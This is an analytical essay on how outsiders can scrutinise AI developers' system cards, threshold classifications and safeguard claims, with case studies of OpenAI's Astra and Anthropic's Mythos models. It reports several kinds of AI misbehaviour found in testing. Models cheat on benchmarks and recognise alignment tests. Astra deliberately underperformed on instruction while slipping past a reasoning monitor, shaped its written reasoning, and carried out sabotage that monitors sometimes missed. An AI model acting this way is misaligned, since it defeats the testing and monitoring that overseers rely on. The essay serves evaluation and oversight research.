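Weak elicitation is the most common suspicion, and the description of the set-up usually shows signs of it. The model may have had only one attempt, a small computing budget or no tools, or it may have refused many questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still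 rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound. If a developer reports results for only one budget, readers cannot know whether scores had stopped rising.

The software around the model, called a harness, also affects test scores. It controls the model's tools, memory and retries. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changes in computing infrastructure alone can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. A small gap between the scores of a new model and its predecessor is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability unless the developer tested both under the same conditions.

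The best protection is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found quality problems such as refusals and tool-use faults. A model that fails because a tool broke may still have the ability being tested. Low scores therefore deserve some suspicion if the system card doesn't describe such a review.

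*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies do too little to elicit their models' full capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to estimate how much this affects the results. It also objects that the companies rarely explain why results that often look strong are supposed to indicate safety, an objection that would apply even if elicitation were perfect.

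A missing human baseline is easy to spot, because the developer compares its model only with its own earlier models. A model can be dangerously capable even if it is only modestly better than the one before it. But human baselines have become less useful for showing that a model is below the danger threshold. SecureBio, which publishes its biology scores on a dashboard, reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. A developer can no longer rely on showing that its model is worse than an expert, so it needs harder tests or another reason to think that the model is below the threshold.

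Developers often don't state in advance what result would put a model over a threshold. Their cards then typically list rising scores and end with an overall judgment. Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example. As Mowshowitz notes, graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but readers cannot tell whether 15 days was close to the threshold. Developers can reasonably reply that no single score should decide the classification. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results before testing and explain any later departure from it. This would take developers little effort and make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the scores.

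A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. The obvious sign is scores near the maximum, but a plateau below 100% can also indicate saturation if the answer key has errors. Another sign is that a developer stops relying on its tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests by February 2026, and the company based its finding about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A saturated test is no longer evidence that a model is safe, but saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since the test may have been easy.

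Leaked questions are a risk whenever a benchmark is public or a model can search the web. A careful developer uses private questions, checks whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it, and publishes corrections. In the change log of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reported finding 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved eight of them. Its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but readers know the effect was this small only because Anthropic checked.

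Models can also cheat without having seen the answers, by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also looks for cheating in its own tests, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to find it.

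The hardest failure to detect occurs when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The evaluation organisation Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of these cases, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The good scores are reassuring, but a model that suspects its honesty is being tested might behave differently when it has no such suspicion.

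Models that know they are being tested do not always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This finding concerns behaviour, not ability, so it is weak evidence about whether models hide dangerous skills. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Readers of a system card can check whether anyone read the model's reasoning during capability tests and reported how often it mentioned being tested. If nobody did, a low score could mean either that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that it hid one.

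### Two calculations

Readers can check some claims with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a test of 50 questions, while experts averaged 55%. If the questions are independent and count equally, the standard error of the model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. The expert average of 55% is well inside that range, so the result doesn't show that the model performs differently from the average expert.

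This matters most when a developer claims that a model is safe. Suppose the developer rules out a dangerous ability if the model scores below 60%, and the model scores 55%. The interval then runs from about 41% to 69%, so the model's true ability may well be above 60%.

Distinguishing 60% from 55% would take about 370 questions, even if the expert average were exact. In practice the average is imprecise because few experts take these tests. In a hypothetical example by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval more than 20 points wide. Running the same 50 questions many times helps less than it seems to, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance in which 50 questions were written.

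The second calculation applies when a developer reports that its safeguards never failed. Suppose testers try 100 times to get a dangerous answer and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A perfect record in 100 trials is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so a developer needs about 3,000 such trials to show that failures happen less than once in a thousand attempts.

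A rate of 3% may be far too high, since someone who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. For capability tests, OpenAI similarly recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. A developer that writes "the model never succeeded" should therefore give the number of trials. The calculation accounts only for chance, however, so 3,000 trials without a success could be as misleading as 100 if the testers used weaker methods than a real attacker would.

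### Anthropic's advice of November 2026

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) covers how to design, run and report tests. It overlaps with STREAM but mainly concerns a different kind of test, the safety evaluation, which Anthropic defines as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. In one example, a user asks about the right dose of a drug. The model can obviously answer, and the test is whether it answers well. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises the recommendations in more detail.

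| | STREAM | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Whether a model responds appropriately |
| Refusals | Report them, because they can hide an ability | Measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal |
| AI graders | Compare them with experts or another grader, and report the agreement | Check them against human experts |
| Uncertainty | Give an interval and the number of runs | Report statistical uncertainty |
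| Test conditions | Describe the version, safeguards, tools and limits | Document the configuration so that others can reproduce the result |

Safety evaluations and capability evaluations treat refusals differently, and this is the difference most likely to confuse a reader. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon passes a safety evaluation. In a capability evaluation, testers can't learn from the same refusal whether the model is able to give the explanation, and someone who gets past the safeguards may obtain it. A developer that calls its new model "safer than its predecessor" may be describing a model that is better at refusing but would be more dangerous than its predecessor without those refusals. Refusal results are evidence about safeguards and can't show that a model is below a capability threshold.

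Some of Anthropic's advice would also improve capability tests. The company warns that people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the opening message well may fail by the fifth. A capability test that asks only single questions has a similar weakness if a real attacker would ask follow-ups. In a separate document linked to its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of transcripts by hand and considering a grader model other than the one being tested.

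Anthropic's precautions could make its future results harder to interpret. Ryan reports that, after incidents during its tests, the company temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This is sensible, given what happened to Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing. But a model may perform worse without the internet than it would for an attacker who gives it access, so readers of Anthropic's next system cards should check which tools the model had when it failed a dangerous task.

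## Checking the step from test results to classification

A risk threshold describes something a model could do in the world, such as helping a team develop a new weapon, but a test measures something narrower, such as how many of 60 questions the model answers correctly. The company therefore has to argue that the test scores show whether the model has reached the threshold, and that argument can be wrong even if every score is accurate.

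### Four kinds of argument

Developers often argue that a model is below a threshold because it fails at a task an attacker would need it to do. This argument works only if the task is necessary and the model really can't do it. It fails if an attacker could avoid the task, get a person to do it, or give the model better tools.

The inference from a low test score to a safe classification also fails if the model underperformed on purpose, which has become harder to rule out. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes an experiment in which OpenAI told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of those made by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform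 covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it hides abilities on its own. But any finding that Astra can't do something now depends partly on the assumption that it isn't hiding the ability.

A developer can also show the model doing the dangerous thing, or something close to it. Weak elicitation can't cause a success, so a demonstration is usually the best evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. It is less convincing if the conditions were easier than those in the threshold, if people gave the model hints, or if the model remembered the answer. In one task on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, Astra failed with the flaw OpenAI had assigned, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

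When tests are inconclusive, the developer may say it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. This is a claim about the developer's evidence, and it is true to some degree of almost any capable model. A critic can challenge it by pointing to a feasible test that would have settled the question. Readers learn little from the statement unless the developer also explains which tests it tried and what they left uncertain.

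Finally, experts may weigh all the evidence and make an overall judgment, as OpenAI's framework allows. This makes sense when tests conflict, but readers usually can't see how much each result counted. The judgment is hard to defend if it leaves important contrary evidence unexplained, or if no plausible set of results would have changed it. A quick check is to find the result in the system card that least fits the conclusion and see whether the developer discusses it.

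### Comparing the evidence with each condition

A more thorough check starts with the exact wording of the threshold, because launch posts often paraphrase it. The wording should come from the framework version in force on the day of the decision. The reader then splits the threshold into separate conditions and notes whether "and" or "or" connects them. If "or" connects two conditions, a model crosses the threshold by meeting either one, so a developer that says the model is below the threshold has to rule out both.

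Next, the reader writes the published evidence beside each condition. Some impressive results will match no condition, and some conditions will have no evidence. The reader can ask the developer about the conditions without evidence. Finally, the reader compares the threshold's wording with earlier versions, because a developer can change a classification by changing the threshold.

OpenAI, for example, classified Astra as below Critical in biology. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human help. The only reason OpenAI gives in the system card for its conclusion is that Astra did not reach the indicative thresholds on four tests. In all four, the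 model predicts the results of laboratory experiments in biology. On one of them, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

These tests are relevant to the first branch, because designing something new probably requires such predictions. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds are preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. But none of the four tests measures whether a model can run the whole process, and the second branch includes known threats, which may not require the ability to design new ones. OpenAI may have good grounds for thinking that no current model can run the whole process, but it doesn't include them in its stated reason, which therefore doesn't address the second branch.

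### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It published no scores, so readers could check OpenAI's response to the finding but not the finding itself. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

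A model can meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The model must produce these exploits "without human intervention", and they must work on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

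| Condition | Announcement, September 1 | Added in the system card, September 3 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits | Exploit chains against a browser and an operating system | Further unknown flaws found in tests by the security firm Irregular | Strong |
| All severity levels | Two severe compromises | A severe flaw in a cloud database | Severe flaws shown, but no results by level |
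| Many systems | One browser, one operating system | 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Fair, mostly from Irregular |
| Hardened | OpenAI describes both targets as hardened | Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened targets" | Mixed |
| Critical, real-world | Both targets are real products | Both are widely deployed; no tests described on industrial or financial systems | Depends on the meaning of "critical" |
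| No human intervention | No details | Experts supervised but could not offer ideas | Strong |
| Second branch: complete new attacks on hardened targets | Nothing specific | 9 of 10 long attack scenarios solved at least once | Weak, because the scenarios may not involve hardened targets |

The most striking result in the announcement, a perfect score on ExploitBench, meets none of these conditions. The test uses known flaws, all in one browser component, and doesn't require the model to break into a complete browser. The scoring is also generous, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra had learned about old flaws in training.

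To address this, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. This is better evidence of skill because the model could hardly have memorised the answers. But all 20 flaws were in the same browser component, so the test can't show that Astra can attack many systems. The result closest to the threshold came as a by-product, when Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

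The case for Critical therefore depends mostly on the tests against the browser and the operating system, and only the card explains how OpenAI ran them. Astra had web access, the targets' source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI forbade them to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

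The missing protections could have invalidated the argument, since a weakened browser is not a hardened target. The later success largely resolves this problem. The experts intervened by noticing the missing protections and setting a new task, but they didn't help with the attack. The announcement doesn't mention any of this.

Irregular's result fits OpenAI's conclusion worst. Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it solved none of the seven in the hardest tier and broke into no fully hardened target. OpenAI reports this without explaining how it fits with a threshold that mentions hardened systems. One possible explanation is that Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, which it had in OpenAI's own tests. Another is that Irregular means something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened". The card defines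 neither term.

On balance, the classification seems reasonable. Browsers and operating systems protect a large share of the world's computers, and waiting until a model had broken into dozens of them would be perverse. If OpenAI is wrong, the main downside is extra safeguards and inconvenience for legitimate users. On a strict reading, though, the evidence for "many" comes mainly from Irregular, and the evidence for "hardened" comes from two products that OpenAI selected and has not named. OpenAI withholds the names because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason for now, but it will be weaker once the makers have fixed the flaws.

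The threshold's wording also needs checking because OpenAI changed it. The 2025 framework refers to "a tool-augmented model", but OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold in August and September. Read literally, the shorter version could require a model to meet the threshold without tools, which would be harder. The omission probably made no difference, because Astra had tools and OpenAI's plain-language summary mentions "the right tools and access".

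The summary also replaces the threshold's phrase "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and leaves out the severity levels. The published evidence fits the summary better than it fits the threshold.

OpenAI was already revising its framework, most of which dates to 2023 according to Axios, but it did not change the threshold between the announcements of August 7 and September 1. Applying the old text on September 1 was the right choice, because readers could compare the finding with the August 7 statement. If a developer changes a threshold during an assessment, it should publish the result under both versions.

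The date of a finding can also affect what the developer has to do. When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and on August 28 restarted a large training run that it had held back. Four days later it declared Astra Critical. In the announcement, OpenAI describes "higher bars" for the safety and security of its training, but it doesn't set out a general Critical standard. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI thought the duty to halt had never applied or thought it had already met the condition for continuing.

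### Claude Mythos 5, dangerous but below the threshold

Anthropic's June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case because the company found the model dangerous but still put it below a threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel ones. The company also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

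Whether these statements conflict depends on what CB-2 means. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the CB-2 threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and says that this talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The argument is that the model can help a team but can't replace these experts, so the main obstacle remains even if the model saves the team a great deal of time.

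The claim about the limiting factor is plausible for a group that has money but can't recruit the right scientists, but less so for a government that already employs them and may instead be short of time or labour. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate these programmes. If CB-2 only covers replacing experts, a model could make existing experts much faster without crossing it. Anthropic could then apply its threshold correctly and still miss one of the dangers it worries about.

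The other claim, that the model can't replace the experts, requires evidence from people using it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, describes Anthropic's tests as focused on whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. If meaningful acceleration is enough to cross CB-2, it's difficult to see how a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers stays below it. Anthropic could reply that the model helps with known weapons, or with parts of the work other than inventing something new. To assess that reply, a reader would need to know which tasks the model helped with and how much it helped.

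The same review found that Anthropic's case depends heavily on studies with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test it found was in the May 28, 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Human studies address the real question more directly than automated tests, but they are slow and usually small.

The most direct test of whether the model can substitute for a rare expert would compare a team that includes one with a similar team that has the model instead. Anthropic's later exercise with Mythos 5.2 gives indirect evidence that it can't. Expert teams using the model scored poorly for feasibility, and if they can't write a feasible plan, less experienced teams with the model probably can't either.

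Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 but below CB-2 in July, and did the same with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the following months. For Opus 5.5, it compared the new model with the one before. Each such comparison may be fair, but several modest improvements can add up to a large one that would not appear in any single card. A reader can check for this by comparing the new model with the last one Anthropic tested in full. The June decision on Mythos 5 predates version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so a reader has to judge it by the earlier text.

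gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that thresholds like this one are biased towards the answer "not crossed". Developers find it much easier to measure whether a model knows facts about weapons than whether it could help to create a new one. If they need clear proof before they declare a threshold crossed, poor tests will keep producing negative findings. The article recommends intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty would lead to more caution. The objection is sound where a developer demands proof of danger. It has less force where the developer demands proof of safety, as OpenAI did with Astra on August 7.

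The negative finding also had little effect at first on what most of the public could use the model for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-access model that shares a system card with Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced safeguards for both thresholds even though it considered only CB-1 crossed. These safeguards reduce the harm if the CB-2 judgment is wrong, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

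### Precautionary classification

Two decisions in 2025 established the practice of acting before the evidence was clear. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections although it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer by itself, as High in biology and chemistry, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

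The argument for treating a model as dangerous when test results are inconclusive is that wrongly treating it as safe may contribute to many deaths, while wrongly treating it as dangerous means spending money on safeguards and annoying legitimate users. Studies in real laboratories could settle some of the open questions, but they take far longer than the gap between releases. OpenAI's framework already commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

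OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how well this can work. After the August 7 statement, the company tightened its internal controls without waiting for a firm answer. It also kept testing and reached a finding within a month.

OpenAI's doubt has lasted much longer in biology. Fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still wrote that its evidence on Astra led it to treat the model as High on precautionary grounds. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

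On one of those tests, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's threshold, the expert score of 80%. Its score rose to 90% only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This is a sensible way to find the highest score Astra might have achieved, but it can't show whether Astra knew the answers to the questions it refused. On the fourth test, Astra scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

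The main argument against precautionary classification is that it leaves the developer little reason to pay for a study that would settle whether the model is dangerous. Once the safeguards are in place, a positive finding would bring few new duties. Other people still need the answer, even if the company can operate safely enough without it. If models at this level help novices make weapons, then a similar model from a developer with weaker safeguards is an urgent problem, and governments should know. If the models don't help, legitimate biologists are putting up with restrictions for little benefit.

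Anthropic's wording can leave a similar doubt. The company "treats" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but "judges" that Mythos 5.1 has them, which might reflect new evidence or just a different writer. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos Preview, lists the threshold as "likely crossed" because the model gave specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. That conclusion rests at least partly on evidence of what the model can do, whereas "cannot rule it out" means that the tests did not exclude the capability. A developer should say which of the two it means.

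A precautionary classification is much more useful if the developer names the study that would settle whether the classification is warranted and gives an expected date for the results. The developer should also say whether it would ever lower the classification. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the measure is temporary or permanent.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it must also judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. This second judgment needs a separate check, because a developer can classify a model correctly and still release it with weak safeguards. OpenAI announced both judgments about Astra together, two days before it published the system card, and declared that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

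The public gets only a summary of the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI says it left out details that could help attackers, which is fair, but the summary also lacks an overall assessment of the remaining risk.

The numbers it does include are hard to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this improvement may come from OpenAI's use of prompts designed to get past its earlier models. The test also leaves out the other layers of protection, so the complete system should do better than 91.5%. But OpenAI doesn't say what refusal rate it needed, whereas for its biology tests it gives an indicative threshold beside each score, so readers can see whether the model passed.

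Outside testers gave mixed evidence. Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, although the card doesn't say how much effort they made. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found some ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI says it has addressed. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on biology and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. About one in six got an answer, though SecureBio had noted in its review of an earlier model that such answers vary in how risky they are.

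The most worrying evidence concerns monitoring, which OpenAI relies on to catch a model that acts against its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute told Astra to control what it wrote in its reasoning, and the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and did not test whether the model does so.

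OpenAI's own experiments are more reassuring about monitors that also have access to the model's actions. In one test, such a monitor caught every successful attack on a decoy system. But in another, Astra sometimes carried out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI also warns that its external monitor may miss misbehaviour or react only after the harm has happened, and that it doesn't cover one of the interfaces customers can use to access Astra.

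OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, several of which are unflattering, but it doesn't explain how it gets from them to "sufficiently minimize". Other developers have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that every company they scored did poorly on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and a developer that hasn't set a limit can't show that the remaining risk is below it.

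Some safeguards need less explanation than others. Almost anyone could confirm Anthropic's block on biology in Fable 5 by asking the model a few ordinary questions, but that wouldn't show whether a determined attacker could get around it. The crude block also shut out legitimate researchers. A more precise filter is better for users, but the developer has to publish more evidence that it works.

Readers can also apply the condition-by-condition method here, using the developer's scenarios for severe harm instead of the threshold's conditions. OpenAI lists three scenarios for cyberattacks: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. The public summary organises its evidence by type of safeguard, so readers can't tell how well the company thinks it has covered each scenario.

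## What outsiders can check without the developer's help

A reader who doubts a system card doesn't need the developer's permission to test the released model, compare the card with other documents, or look at what the company's models have done in real use. These checks can expose a false safety claim, but they can rarely confirm that a model is safe.

### Testing the released model

Outsiders can disprove a developer's claim that a released model can't do something by getting the model to do it. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or they may not have tried hard enough, so a public test shows only the minimum a model can do.

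The best-known public measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model can complete about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for public models, with the analysis code and raw data. METR warns that it may measure a model long after release or not at all, so readers may find no figure for the model they want to check.

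Because METR publishes its data, other people can check its work. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some of those times come from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the estimates for individual models were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the estimates would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate could also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

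For a classification, the estimate for one model matters more than the trend, but it is also less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limit. Harder tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that they become more expensive to create as models improve, partly because people have to attempt them too.

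METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported how well public models can help with AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can evidently pass that bar without producing anything METR considers useful, so readers need to know where the graders set it.

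Public tests can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. Benchmarks probably do favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But outsiders can't inspect the company records that his correction depends on, while anyone can rerun METR's analysis.

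METR isn't wholly independent of the companies either. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies provide most of METR's money, but that the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing.

Other public tests measure how models behave. Gray Swan, a startup that also does commercial work for AI laboratories, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting attacks hidden in the text a model reads, and an open model from Nvidia was the worst, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time.

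Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and Nvidia's poor result is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't flatter its partners. A firm's customers could still influence which tests it builds. The tracker can help check a claim such as "our model rarely cheats", but it measures behaviour, so it can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold for weapons or hacking.

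Outsiders can also test safeguards directly. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI looked for reusable ways around the safeguards of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found hundreds for two models and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The search included 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model. By the 3/n rule, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work on the two models for which it found none. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

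A model can pass a test like this by refusing almost everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* guards against that by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one and reporting both results. Scale AI also keeps some of its requests private so developers can't train their models on them.

### Why a low score on a released model proves little

An outsider who gave Claude Fable 5 a virology test at its release would have learned that Anthropic's block on biology queries worked, but almost nothing about what the model knew. The model could have scored near zero even if it would have outscored most virologists without the block.

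Evaluators with special access can avoid this problem. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, neither of which the public gets. Raw reasoning can also help testers notice cheating, which METR detected more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating. An outsider who saw only the final answers could easily have counted some of those attempts as successes.

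The model on sale may also be a different version from the one in the system card, or have a different computing budget or tools. The developer may change the filters after launch without renaming the product, so two people who test it a month apart may get different results without being able to see why. A public score that differs from the card's is a reason to ask the developer about the set-up before accusing it of misreporting.

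Public testing can miss the models that matter most for a threshold on automated research, because the most capable models may not be on sale. METR saw Anthropic's test scores for three internal models that were better than any public one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores made it untenable to argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued this.

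### Comparing one document with the next

Outsiders can compare documents for free, and the most useful comparisons are between claims about the same model. If a developer says that a model can't do something and a later report shows the same model doing it with better tools, the first claim was wrong, but if only a newer model can do it, the first claim may have been right. Corrections are also worth checking. For example, human reviewers cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by about half, and a reader can ask whether the developer reconsidered any decision that relied on the old figure.

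Estimates of how much Anthropic's research has sped up show the limits of this method. The Opus 5.5 card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure in November was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Because METR's interval includes both earlier figures, the three estimates do not establish a steady acceleration. METR also explained that its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it had counted models that Anthropic had not yet released.

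Readers can confirm that this explanation is consistent with the documents, but they can't repeat the calculation. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

By comparing results, outsiders can also connect findings that look minor on their own. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together these results raise the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose, which Mowshowitz says worries him. Chance or extra refusals could explain a small drop just as well. Readers can't tell from the card which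 explanation is right, but they can put that specific question to OpenAI.

OpenAI also reported that the models had become easier to talk into answering dangerous requests, and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. Disclosures like this make the rest of a card somewhat more credible, because a company that only wanted to look good could have left them out.

### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

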